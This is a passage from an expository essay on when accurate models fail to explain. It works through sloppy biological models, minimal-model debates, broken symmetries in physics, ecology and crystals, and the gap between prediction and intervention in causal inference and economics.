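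Sloppiness also makes a good fit weak evidence about the mechanism. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that one pathway in a model may, with adjusted parameters, reproduce the effect of two parallel pathways in the cell. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of cell division in frog eggs, one with 13 free parameters and one with three. Both produce similar oscillations. In the larger model, changes in some reaction rates can compensate for changes in others, so a wide range of rates fits a period of 40 minutes. The smaller model replaces part of the network with an experimentally measured response, which narrows the range. Its success shows that a model can explain the rhythm without describing every molecule, though explaining the measured response would take the larger model.

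### Whether a false model can explain

Philosophers disagree about whether models like these explain or only predict. The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld described a good minimal model as the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such caricatures explain because we can show that the details distinguishing them from real systems are irrelevant to the behaviour being studied, rather than because they resemble those systems.

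Batterman and Rice's main example is a model of a fluid as particles that hop on a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. Averaged over many particles, the model's flow matches that of a real fluid in a pipe, fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls. Batterman and Rice use the renormalization group to argue that any system will flow like this if its parts affect only nearby parts, conserve quantities such as momentum and have certain symmetries, and that the other properties of real molecules make no difference.

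The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a different account in the book *Depth*. On his account, we explain an event by starting with its causes and removing everything we can without losing the result, so that only the factors that made a difference remain. An idealization is a false statement about something that made no difference. For example, textbooks often derive Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, by assuming that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but the law would hold either way, and Strevens thinks the false assumption is a way of saying that collisions make no difference. On this view, the explanation consists of the true parts of the model, and the false parts are harmless.

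In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015), the philosopher Marc Lange objects that Batterman and Rice cannot account for the direction of explanation. If the Ising model explains the behaviour of water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should explain the behaviour of the Ising model equally well, which no physicist would say. Lange also argues that belonging to a universality class is a feature the model shares with water, so Batterman and Rice's account relies on shared features, like the accounts they reject.

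McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain why such different systems behave alike, not why any one of them behaves as it does. The model is then neither what explains nor what is explained, so the question of the direction of explanation does not arise.

This answers the objection, but it means that the Ising model does not explain the behaviour of water by itself. The explanation comes from the renormalization-group argument, whose assumptions about water are true: the forces between molecules act over short distances, the fluid extends in three dimensions, and its density can be above or below average. This favours Strevens's view that a model explains through its true parts. The grid is useful because physicists can calculate with it more easily than with other members of the class.

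Lange's remaining objection is that an explanation doesn't have to show why the shared features are the ones that matter. Batterman and Rice seem to have the better case here, because unless an explanation shows this, it is hard to know whether the shared features are enough. In mean-field theory, as in a real magnet, spins line up with their neighbours and heat disturbs them, but the theory gives the wrong exponent.

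Strevens's test also shows that an idealization can help explain one fact but not another. Replacing a spin's neighbours with their average makes no difference to whether a cubic grid has a critical temperature, so mean-field theory can help explain why it has one. But the replacement affects the value of that temperature and the exponent, and on a line it affects whether the spins order at all.

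Researchers who use sloppy models in biology usually have no general argument that the missing details are irrelevant. They have found only that a model can fit certain data without them. Gelens and colleagues point out that parts missing from a successful reduced model may still play a causal role in the cell. Drugs and mutations act on individual proteins, so a parameter that did not affect the fit may matter a great deal to a doctor choosing which protein to block.

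## Broken symmetries that an accurate model can miss

A model can also be wrong because it treats two things as identical when they differ slightly. Such a model assumes a symmetry, because swapping the two would not change the model. If the real system breaks the symmetry, some measurements may agree with the model almost perfectly while others clearly contradict it.

### Two substances with one decay rate

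Suppose a sample contains one unit each of two radioactive substances, which decay at rates of 0.9 and 1.1. After a time *t*, an amount *e*^(−0.9*t*) of the slower one remains and *e*^(−1.1*t*) of the faster one. A model that gives both substances the average rate, 1, predicts a total of 2*e*^(−*t*). At early times the true total is very nearly

2*e*^(−*t*) × (1 + 0.005*t*²)

The model's total is therefore too low by about 0.01*t*²*e*^(−*t*). This error is largest at *t* = 2, when it is about 0.005, compared with a starting total of 2.

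An experimenter who measures the two substances separately will notice the problem much sooner. At *t* = 1 the amounts are 0.407 and 0.333, but the model predicts that they are equal. The difference of 0.074 is nearly fourteen times the model's largest early error in the total.

The model's predicted total also becomes inaccurate after enough time. With a million atoms of each substance, it predicts that 91 atoms will remain at *t* = 10. About 140 remain, 123 of the slower-decaying substance and 17 of the faster, so the prediction is 35 per cent too low.

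The total and the difference behave so differently because swapping the two substances leaves the total unchanged but reverses the sign of the difference. Let the split be ε, so that the rates are 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the swap turns ε into −ε. The formula for the total therefore can't contain a term proportional to ε, and its first correction is proportional to ε². The formula for the difference can't contain a constant term or a term in ε², so it starts with a term proportional to ε. Halving the split therefore cuts the largest early error in the total to a quarter, about 0.0014, but only halves the difference at *t* = 1, to 0.037.

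The same reasoning applies to other symmetries. When a symmetry is broken by a small amount ε, smooth quantities that the symmetry leaves unchanged shift in proportion to ε², while quantities that change sign under it usually shift in proportion to ε.

Fibich, Gavious and Solan (2012), in *The averaging principle*, proved a version of the second-order rule for any number of parts. If an outcome varies smoothly with the parts' properties and stays the same when parts are swapped, then treating unequal parts as if each were average causes only a second-order error. A spread of 10 per cent typically causes an error of about 1 per cent. They tested this by simulating a queue in which 28 customers an hour arrive at eight servers whose average speed is five customers an hour. When the servers' speeds ranged from 2.75 to 6.75 customers an hour, treating them as equal predicted the number of customers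 present to within about 2 per cent. Even with speeds from 0.5 to 8.5, the error was below 10 per cent.

A second-order error is small only if the coefficient of ε² is not too large. In the decay example, the true total exceeds the model's by a fraction of about ε²*t*²/2, so the coefficient is 2 at *t* = 2 and 50 at *t* = 10.

### Mirror symmetry and the weak force

Until 1957, physicists believed that all fundamental forces obey mirror symmetry, or *parity*, meaning that the mirror image of any process is possible and equally likely. According to the American Physical Society's *October 1956* (2022), the physicist Wolfgang Pauli refused to believe that God was "a weak left-hander". "Weak" referred to the weak force, which makes a nucleus emit an electron and a neutrino in beta decay.

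Two unstable particles raised doubts about parity conservation. Their nearly identical masses and lifetimes suggested that they were one particle, but one decayed into two pions and the other into three, which a single particle could not do if parity held. Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, considered whether there was only one particle and the weak force broke parity, then looked for evidence against this idea.

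Lee and Yang found strong evidence that parity is conserved in electromagnetism and the strong force, which holds nuclei together. For instance, a measurement on the neutron limited any mixing of states with opposite parity to about 3 parts in 10¹³. But this test was far too coarse to detect a violation confined to the weak force, which would cause mixing of only about 1 part in 10²⁴. They concluded that parity conservation in weak decays was "only an extrapolated hypothesis".

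This was surprising, because physicists had studied beta decay for decades. Lee and Yang explained why those experiments had no bearing on the question. Let *C* be the strength of the part of the weak force that obeys parity, and *C*′ the strength of a possible part that breaks it. A mirror reverses the sign of *C*′ and leaves *C* alone. But it does not change the total decay rate, the spread of electron energies or the angle between the electron and the neutrino. None of these quantities can therefore contain the product *CC*′, which would change sign. They depend only on

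*C*² + *C*′²

Physicists had found the strength of the force by fitting it to such measurements. If *C* and *C*′ were both 1, a theory with *C* equal to √2 and *C*′ equal to zero would have given the same rates and spectra. In this case the fitted strength absorbs even the second-order error, so more precise measurements of the same kind would not have exposed it. The parity-obeying theory was right about rates much as Kepler's vicarious hypothesis was right about longitudes.

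To detect *C*′, an experimenter has to measure something that a mirror reverses. Imagine a nucleus spinning anticlockwise as seen from above, with a mirror lying flat beneath it. The reflected nucleus spins the same way, but an electron that flies upwards flies downwards in the mirror. If mirror images are equally likely, as many electrons must fly up as down. Lee and Yang proposed lining up the spins of cobalt-60 nuclei and counting electrons at different angles θ to the spin. The number would be proportional to

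1 + α cos θ

where α is proportional to *CC*′. In the simplest case, with every nucleus lined up, their formula makes the size of α equal to 2*CC*′/(*C*² + *C*′²) times the electron's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. If *C*′ were a tenth of *C*, it would raise the decay rate by 1 per cent, but it would make α about 0.2 for the fastest electrons.

### The cobalt-60 experiment

Chien-Shiung Wu of Columbia University carried out this test with low-temperature physicists at the US National Bureau of Standards. Heat scrambles the direction of nuclear spins, so the nuclei had to be extremely cold. In *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957) report growing a crystal layer containing the cobalt, about 0.05 millimetres thick, on a salt that cools when a strong magnetic field is removed. They then raised a coil around the apparatus and used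 its field to line up the spins either upwards or downwards.

An anthracene crystal, which flashes when electrons hit it, sat about 2 centimetres above the cobalt. The flashes travelled up a plastic rod more than a metre long to a detector. Cobalt-60 also emits gamma rays, and when the nuclei are lined up, the rays differ in intensity between the poles and the equator. Two gamma-ray counters therefore tracked how well the spins were aligned.

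The crystal recorded more electrons when the spins pointed down, away from it, than when they pointed up. This difference and the unevenness in the gamma rays disappeared together over about six minutes as the cobalt warmed. The direction of the field then made no difference to the count.

The team also checked for effects of the magnetic field on the apparatus. Reversing the field used for cooling did not reverse the result, so leftover magnetism in the sample was not the cause. The large difference did not appear when they used a cobalt solution dried on a plastic disk, which did not get cold enough to align the nuclei.

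The measured α was about −0.4, so electrons were more than twice as likely to fly directly against the spin as directly along it. The spins were only about 60 per cent aligned, and Wu and colleagues estimated that full alignment would give a magnitude of at least about 0.7. This estimate was rough, since Lee and Yang's formula allows no more than 0.6 for these electrons, which moved at 0.6 times the speed of light. But it put the violation close to the largest possible, with *C* and *C*′ about equal in size. The violation had not shown up in the rates and spectra.

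Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich already knew of Wu's preliminary result and almost at once found a violation in a different decay. They stopped a beam of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in a block of carbon and used a magnetic field to turn the muons' spins. The number of electrons reaching a fixed counter rose and fell as the spins turned.

### Matter and antimatter

The cobalt result also implied that the weak force breaks charge conjugation, the symmetry between particles and their antiparticles. For a while, the combination of charge conjugation and parity, called *CP* symmetry, still seemed to hold. Under *CP* symmetry, a process and the mirror image of its antimatter version are equally likely.

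CP symmetry forbids the long-lived neutral kaon from decaying into two pions. In October 1964, *Physics Today* reported that a team from Princeton had found 45 ± 9 such decays among 22,700, or about 2 in 1,000. To check that these were pairs of pions, the experimenters put tungsten in the beam to produce short-lived kaons, which routinely decay into two pions. The masses and angles measured for the two sets of decays matched.

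The Particle Data Group (2016) gives the size of this violation as a parameter ε of about 2.3 × 10⁻³. The decay rate depends on the square of ε, so the long-lived kaon decays into two pions only about 5 millionths as fast as the short-lived one. But it lives about 570 times longer, so about 3 in 1,000 of its decays produce two pions. Two-thirds of those produce charged pions, the kind that the Princeton team detected. This second-order effect was noticeable because the symmetric theory predicted that the long-lived kaon would never decay into two pions.

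A first-order effect appeared in other decays of the long-lived kaon, which can produce a muon of either charge. CP symmetry requires equal numbers of the two. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, Dorfan, Enstrom and colleagues measured the ratio of decays with a positive muon to decays with a negative one as 1.0081 ± 0.0027. The difference between the two rates, divided by their sum, is about 0.4 per cent, which is of the same order as ε.

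Physicists later observed CP violation in other mesons, which consist of a quark and an antiquark. They did not observe it in baryons, the three-quark particles that include protons and neutrons, until 2025. *Observation of charge-parity symmetry breaking in baryon decays* (LHCb collaboration, 2025) compared a heavy relative of the proton, which contains a beauty quark, with its antiparticle. The heavy particle can decay into a proton, a kaon and two pions. The collaboration counted about 41,840 of these decays and about 38,850 of the antimatter version, a difference of 3.7 per cent of the total.

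Part of this difference had causes other than CP violation. Proton collisions produce slightly more of the baryon than of its antiparticle, and detectors made of matter respond differently to the two. The collaboration measured these effects in a similar decay where it expected no CP violation, and subtracted 1.25 per cent. The remaining asymmetry was 2.45 ± 0.46 ± 0.10 per cent, 5.2 standard deviations from zero. The first uncertainty comes from the sample sizes, and the second from the corrections and the fitting method. In decays where the proton and the two pions came from a single short-lived particle, the asymmetry was 5.4 per cent.

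These results also show that a quantity that changes sign under a symmetry can be zero even though the symmetry is broken. The baryon can decay by two routes, and in quantum theory the contributions of the routes interfere like waves. The asymmetry is

2 sin Δδ sin Δφ / (*r* + 1/*r* + 2 cos Δδ cos Δφ)

Here *r* is the ratio of the sizes of the two contributions, and Δφ and Δδ are two parts of the phase difference between them. Only Δφ changes sign for antimatter, so it is the source of the CP violation. But the asymmetry is zero if Δδ is zero, whatever the value of Δφ, and small if one contribution is much larger than the other. Decays of the same baryon into just a proton and one meson show no asymmetry, to a precision of 0.7 per cent, although a corresponding decay of a beauty meson has an asymmetry of 23.6 per cent. The LHCb collaboration notes that contributions with opposite signs may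 also partly cancel in an average over many kinds of decay.

### A forest of equivalent species

The ecologist Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory of biodiversity, published as a book in 2001, assumes that trees of every species have the same chances of dying, reproducing, migrating and giving rise to new species. *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* calls neutrality a symmetry assumption because swapping the names of two species would change nothing in the theory. In a neutral model of a forest, one randomly chosen tree dies at each step. Its replacement is either an immigrant from the surrounding region or the offspring of a randomly chosen local tree.

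Real species differ in their traits, the conditions they prefer and how well they compete. Yet neutral theory closely reproduces the pattern of common and rare species in a 50-hectare forest plot on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, which contains more than 100,000 trees and shrubs of roughly 300 species. Ecologists summarize the pattern by counting how many species have one tree, two or three trees, four to seven trees, and so on. In *Neutral theory and relative species abundance in ecology*, Volkov, Banavar and colleagues (2003) reported that neutral theory fitted these counts better than the usual alternative, a lognormal curve, and with fewer free parameters.

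Others disagreed. Mutshinda (2008) recounts in *Species abundance dynamics* that one analysis in 2003 favoured the lognormal curve, one in 2004 favoured it slightly, one in 2005 found the neutral theory as good or slightly better, and a fourth rejected both. Mutshinda thought such arguments about small differences in fit were unlikely to advance the field.

Models with very different assumptions fit these counts too. *Species diversity rises exponentially with the number of available resources* describes a model in which species differ in how they compete for eight resources. This model fits the Barro Colorado counts almost as well as the neutral theory does. Pueyo, He and Zillio (2007), in *The maximum entropy formalism and the idiosyncratic theory of biodiversity*, used a method from statistical physics to study a huge family of models in which each species can have its own peculiarities.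 They concluded that most plausible models produce the same patterns and that neutral models are only a subset of these.

In *Niche and neutral models predict asymptotically equivalent species abundance distributions*, Chisholm and Pacala divided a community into separate niches and reached a similar conclusion for forests with many species. A reply, *Independent species in independent niches behave neutrally*, calls their result an artefact.

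The counts do not record which species is which, so they are unchanged when species swap names. But the second-order rule does not explain why the neutral theory fits, because even small differences have large effects over many generations in Hubbell's model. The split between two decay rates likewise has a large effect at late times. A species with any lasting advantage takes over almost the whole simulated forest. The theory fits well because many different processes lead to similar counts, so the fit provides little evidence about which process is at work.

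### Testing how the forest changes

Changes over time provide a better test. In Hubbell's model each birth or death is an independent chance event, so a population's typical change is proportional to the square root of its size. If chance adds or removes about 10 trees in a species with 100, it adds or removes about 100 in a species with 10,000, which is only 1 per cent. Common species should therefore be very stable. But a drought or a pest can affect every tree of a species at once, and if it kills 5 per cent of them, the common species loses 500 trees.

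*A generalized neutral theory explains static and dynamic properties of biotic communities* (Kalyuzhny, Kadmon and Shnerb, 2014) presents a rival model in which each species' success in reproducing varies randomly over time. All species do equally well in the long run, but at any moment some have an advantage. The model has two extra parameters, one for the size of the variations and one for how long they last.

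The two models fit the counts of common and rare species on Barro Colorado Island almost equally well, with *R*² values of 0.930 for Hubbell's and 0.927 for the rival, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their predictions of how much populations changed between 1985 and 2005 differ clearly. Changes like those observed would have a probability below 0.0001 under Hubbell's model and about 0.09 under the rival. The rival also correctly predicted that the changes grow faster with population size than Hubbell's model allows, except in the smallest populations, and it better matched how quickly the mix of species drifted from its starting point. Kalyuzhny and colleagues used the same parameter values for all three tests.

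Hubbell's model also implies that common species can take billions of years to die out. According to *Statistical Mechanics of Ecological Systems* (2015), the model makes this error and makes common species too stable because it assumes that separate births and deaths are the only source of randomness.

The same issue arose recently over graptoloids, an extinct group of plankton. Researchers had taken the high extinction rate of young graptoloid species as support for neutral theory. *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory* (Johnson, 2025) showed that a simple model in which species have separate niches and do not compete can produce the same pattern. Johnson recommends the approach of Kalyuzhny and colleagues, who took parameters directly from data and tested the model on several patterns.

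Requiring one model to match several patterns at once also reveals problems in spatial versions of the theory. May, Huth and Wiegand (2015), in *Moving beyond abundance distributions*, compared such a model with six patterns from Barro Colorado Island. It could match each pattern separately, but at most five at once. O'Dwyer and Cornell (2018), in *Cross-scale neutral ecology and the maintenance of biodiversity*, found that the neutral model that fits tropical forests regionally is incompatible with the one that fits them locally.

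Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest*, divided the Barro Colorado plot into squares and measured which of the 100 most common species tended to occur together. With squares less than about 25 to 30 metres wide, the pattern of associations differed from that of a neutral model. With larger squares, the model reproduced most of the pattern, although the strongest few associations were still stronger than predicted.

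Zgaga and colleagues also calculated the probability that two trees a given distance apart belong to the same species. From 25 to 500 metres, this probability falls steadily with the logarithm of the distance, as the neutral theory predicts. At 5 metres, pairs of the same species are 15 to 21 per cent more common than that trend implies, whereas in the neutral model they are less common than the trend. Because the team had fitted the model to the slope at large distances, the mismatch at short distances is more informative than the agreement at large ones. Differences in soil explained some but not all of the associations between species.

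### Crystals that are cubic only on average

Physicists use a similar statistic, the *pair distribution function*, to check whether a crystal is as symmetrical as it seems. It measures how likely one atom is to lie at a given distance from another. The usual way to find a crystal's structure is to shine X-rays on it and measure the sharp spots of scattered radiation, called Bragg peaks. These come from the pattern that repeats throughout the crystal, so they give the average position of each atom. Weaker, diffuse scattering between the peaks depends on how individual places differ from the average. Physicists calculate the pair distribution function from both kinds of scattering.

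The semiconductor gallium indium arsenide is a simple case. Its average structure is cubic, with gallium and indium atoms sharing the same set of sites. In a half-and-half mixture, that structure implies that every metal atom is about 2.52 ångströms from its arsenic neighbours (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). But the natural length of a gallium–arsenic bond is 2.437 ångströms, and that of an indium–arsenic bond is 2.610. Petkov, Jeong and colleagues, in *High real-space resolution measurement of the local structure of Ga₁₋ₓInₓAs*, cooled samples to 10 kelvins to reduce the atoms' motion and used X-rays of much higher energy than usual. They found two separate bond lengths, each close to its natural value. The average structure's length falls between them, so hardly any real bond has it.

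The distortion in this alloy is fixed, because it depends on which atom occupies which site. In other crystals it changes constantly. Methylammonium lead iodide, a solar-cell material, is built from octahedra, each with a lead atom at the centre and six iodine atoms at the corners. Above about 330 kelvins, its Bragg peaks show a cubic crystal with upright octahedra. In *Direct Observation of Dynamic Symmetry Breaking above Room Temperature* (2016), Beecher, Semonin and colleagues examined the pair distribution function at 350 kelvins. The cubic structure fitted best for atoms 12 to 50 ångströms apart, but structures with tilted octahedra fitted better for atoms 2 to 8 ångströms apart. The team estimated that octahedra tilt together in patches 1 to 3 nanometres wide.

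Calculations by the same team indicate that this happens because an octahedron has slightly less energy when it tilts either way than when it stands upright. The law is therefore still symmetric even though the state of any one patch is not, as with a ruler that bows left or right when its ends are pushed together.

In the cobalt experiment, the nuclei all favour the same side, so a direction-dependent quantity reveals the broken symmetry even when averaged over a vast number of them. In the crystal, however, patches tilt in opposite directions, so the average tilt is zero. To detect the tilting, an experimenter needs a quantity that depends on how far the octahedra tilt but not on which way, such as the distances between neighbouring atoms.

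Other crystals of this family behave similarly. *Thermal history controls the optoelectronic response of lead halide perovskites* (2026) reports pancake-shaped patches of tilted octahedra in caesium lead bromide and caesium lead chloride when both are cubic on average. The structure within the patches resembles the less symmetrical one that the whole crystal has at lower temperatures.

The hidden tilting affects how electrons behave. Beecher and colleagues note that electrons in methylammonium lead iodide scatter about every 5 femtoseconds, while the patches change over picoseconds, hundreds of times more slowly. The tilted structure is therefore effectively frozen as an electron moves through it. According to *Band-like Carriers in a Soft, Anharmonic Lattice* (2026), using the ideal cubic structure to calculate the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, causes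 errors "that are not small". The cubic structure averages over the tilts and, like mean-field theory, which replaces a spin's neighbours with their average, leaves out variations that affect the result.

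## Predicting what happens and predicting the effects of interventions

Physicists found the hidden tilting in crystals by analysing a different quantity from the same undisturbed sample. But some errors show up only when someone changes the system from outside, no matter how many quantities an observer records while it is undisturbed.

### Two models with the same forecasts

Suppose two quantities, *X* and *Y*, vary from day to day around an average of zero. In one model *X* is the cause. It has a variance of 1, and

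*Y* = 0.8*X* + noise of variance 0.36

In the other model *Y* is the cause. It has a variance of 1, and

*X* = 0.8*Y* + noise of variance 0.36

In both models the cause and the noise follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. In the first, the variance of *Y* is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and the product of *X* and *Y* averages 0.8. The same arithmetic gives the second model the same variances and average product. These numbers determine the joint distribution, so the two models assign the same probability to every possible set of records. When *X* = 2, the best prediction for *Y* is 1.6 under either model, with an average squared error of 0.36.

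Now suppose someone intervenes to set *X* to 2. If the first model is true, *Y* will average 1.6. If the second is true, *X* is only an effect of *Y*, so changing it leaves the average of *Y* at 0. In that case, a forecaster who still predicted 1.6 would have an average squared error of 3.56, about ten times as large as before.

A third model fits the same records. In this model, a hidden quantity *Z* of variance 1 causes both *X* and *Y*, and each equals 0.894*Z* plus its own noise of variance 0.2.

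| Model | Forecast of *Y* on seeing *X* = 2 | Average *Y* after setting *X* to 2 | Average *X* after setting *Y* to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X* causes *Y* | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| *Y* causes *X* | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| *Z* causes both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

A century of daily records could not separate the three models, but ten trials of each experiment almost certainly would.

### What observation leaves open

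Statisticians draw causal models as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences among the variables. This happens when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*, where two unlinked variables both point to a third. Three variables have 25 possible graphs without loops, which fall into 11 families of equivalent graphs. If every pair of variables is linked, any causal order fits the data, so with ten variables, 3,628,800 orders fit. According to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), standard methods for finding causal graphs from observations can identify only a graph's family, even with infinite data.

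Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They build on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. The first level includes questions such as what a symptom tells us about a disease. The second includes whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache, and the third whether it was the aspirin that cured yesterday's headache.

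The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any causal model, another model gives the same answers to every question at one level of the hierarchy but a different answer to some question at the next. "Almost any" means that a model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions at the step from observation to intervention, so every causal model has a rival that makes all the same predictions about observations but a different prediction about the effect of some intervention.

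One of their examples is an imaginary drug for a disease to which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance. The drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Resistance usually causes high blood pressure, and doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, so it mostly reaches the people it helps. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took it survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. These figures are accurate forecasts as long as doctors prescribe in the same way. But if doctors gave the drug to every patient, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to none.

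Experiments also leave some causal questions open. Suppose that in a randomized trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients survive. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have lived. Both models predict the same results in every such trial, but they differ about a patient who took the treatment and died. The first implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second that the treatment caused the death.

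### Assumptions that recover the direction

Under the theorem, an observer can still learn about causes from observational data, but only by bringing some causal assumption to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues connect this requirement with the adage "no causes-in, no causes-out".

In the drug example, suppose the records include blood pressure, and assume that doctors chose patients by blood pressure and otherwise at random. Among treated patients with high blood pressure, everyone survived. Among the other treated patients, 1.6 per cent did. About 24 per cent of all patients have high blood pressure, so if everyone took the drug the survival rate would be

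0.2375 × 100 + 0.7625 × 1.6 = 25 per cent

This is the right answer, and nobody had to run a trial to get it. But the records can't confirm the assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a rival model that produces exactly the same records, but in which the drug has no effect and whatever makes doctors depart from their usual practice also affects survival directly. In that model, 44 per cent would survive whether everyone took the drug or nobody did.

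Other assumptions can settle which of two variables is the cause. Suppose *X* and *Y* are correlated, and a third quantity, *W*, is correlated with *Y* but not with *X*. If *Y* caused *X*, then *W* should also be correlated with *X*. So *X* causes *Y*, provided that there are no hidden common causes and no effects that happen to cancel exactly. The second condition, usually called *faithfulness*, can fail when a cause acts along two routes with opposite effects.

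According to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), the direction may also be recoverable if the noise takes a different form. Suppose *X* causes *Y* as in the first model, but *X* and the noise are spread evenly over a range instead of following the bell curve. With the same variances, *X* lies between −1.73 and 1.73 and the noise between −1.04 and 1.04. The spread of *Y* around 0.8*X* is then the same for every value of *X*, but the spread of *X* changes with *Y*. When *Y* is 0, *X* can be anything from −1.30 to 1.30, but when *Y* is 2, *X* must be between 1.20 and 1.73. Anyone who assumes that the noise is independent of the cause can therefore tell that *X* is the cause. The normal distribution is the only case in which a straight-line relation has independent noise in both directions.

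Time order is a weaker guide. An effect cannot come before its cause, but a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

### Explaining as answering what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of explanation on the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. *Making Things Happen* (2003) holds that an explanation lets us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, and that for causal explanations these questions are about what would happen under an intervention. An intervention on *X* can change *Y* only by changing *X*, and it can't be correlated with other causes of *Y*. Nobody has to be able to carry it out, so the Moon can be a cause of the tides although no one can move it.

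On this account, a relation explains if it is *invariant*, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch until someone stretches it too far, and the rule explains the pull within that limit. Explanation comes in degrees because one relation may hold under more interventions than another. The flagpole's shadow does not explain the pole's height because changing the shadow alone does not change the pole.

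Some what-if questions don't correspond to any intervention. Physicists can calculate that planets would have no stable orbits if space had more than three dimensions, and this seems to explain something about the solar system. But nobody can say what adding a dimension would involve. Woodward discusses this case and allows that not every explanation is causal.

### Friedman's "as if" and the Phillips curve

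Economists have long argued about whether a model that predicts well also needs true assumptions. Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* is the best-known argument that it does not. Economists commonly assume that firms calculate how to maximize profit, and critics objected that managers do no such calculations. Friedman answered that firms need only behave *as if* they did. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls, and to the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each one sought the most sunlight. He judged a theory by whether it correctly predicts what it is meant to account for.

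Friedman expected firms to behave this way because, he argued, those far from maximum profit tend to go out of business. But this is a claim about a real cause, and it suggests where the "as if" assumption might fail, for instance with a monopoly that has no competitors to drive it out.

Paul Samuelson replied in 1963 that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, so a theory with a false assumption has at least one false consequence, which counts against it however many others are true. Friedman could answer that he cared only about certain consequences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's 1992 essay *Why Look Under the Hood?* gives a reply that works even if we grant this. Someone buying a used car cares only about how it will drive, but a road test is not the only useful check. A buyer who already knew how the car would perform on every future trip could ignore the engine. Real buyers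 have only one short drive to go on, so they can learn something more about future trips from a cracked hose. Likewise, economists who know that an assumption is false have a reason to doubt the theory in conditions where nobody has tried it.

Shmueli quotes a 2002 remark that economists still disagreed about "whether prediction per se is a legitimate objective of economic science".

The Phillips curve is an example of a relation that failed in new conditions. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips reported that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had risen faster when unemployment was low. American prices seemed to follow a similar pattern in the 1960s, when unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969 and inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. Some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But in 1975 the United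 States had 8.5 per cent unemployment and 9.1 per cent inflation, partly because of a steep rise in oil prices. Friedman and Edmund Phelps, however, had already argued in the late 1960s that the relation would not last, because workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices.

A small model shows how this works. Suppose inflation equals the rate people expect plus half the number of percentage points by which unemployment is below 6. While people expect 2 per cent, the records follow the line

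inflation = 5 − 0.5 × unemployment

An economist can fit this line and forecast well with it as long as policy stays the same. The line implies that 4 per cent unemployment comes with 3 per cent inflation. A government that holds unemployment at 4 per cent will get 3 per cent inflation in the first year. But if people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's, inflation will reach 4 per cent in the second year and 12 per cent in the tenth.

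Robert Lucas turned this into a general argument in 1976. The fitted equations in large economic models depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the equations. Lucas accepted that such models could make good short-term forecasts, but argued that this had no bearing on whether they could compare the effects of different policies. In his version of the Phillips curve, sellers raise output when they mistake a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own goods. If the government keeps prices rising at a steady rate, sellers allow for it, and the inflation does not raise employment.

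In the *X* and *Y* example, setting *X* leaves the true equation for *Y* unchanged, and the mistake is to use a forecast that runs from effect to cause. In Lucas's case, the forecast may run from cause to effect, but the intervention changes the relation itself. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. His argument shows that a fitted relation can shift when policy changes, but not that it must shift by much. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature and found almost no studies that demonstrated the problem empirically.

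Friedman and Phelps had foreseen the problem by asking how workers and firms form expectations, which is the kind of examination of a model's assumptions that Hausman recommends.

### The nerve equations of Hodgkin and Huxley

In biology, the standard example of a predictive model whose explanatory value is disputed is a model of the nerve impulse. An impulse is a brief spike in the voltage across the membrane of an axon, the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. When the voltage is free to change, it affects how easily ions cross the membrane, and the flow of ions changes the voltage, so recordings of natural impulses mix the two effects.

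Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley separated the effects of voltage and current in the squid giant axon with the *voltage clamp*, which holds the voltage at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there. They also changed the sodium concentration outside the fibre. When it was low enough, the current reversed direction but rose and fell over the same time course. They concluded that the voltage, not the current, controls the membrane's permeability.

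Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current*, fitted these equations to the clamp records:

potassium conductance = maximum × *n*⁴

sodium conductance = maximum × *m*³*h*

Each of *n*, *m* and *h* lies between 0 and 1, and the voltage determines both the level it moves towards and how fast it moves. When the voltage inside the axon rises, *m* grows quickly, *n* grows slowly and *h* shrinks. Sodium therefore rushes in and drives the voltage up. Then the sodium flow shuts off, and potassium flows out and brings the voltage down.

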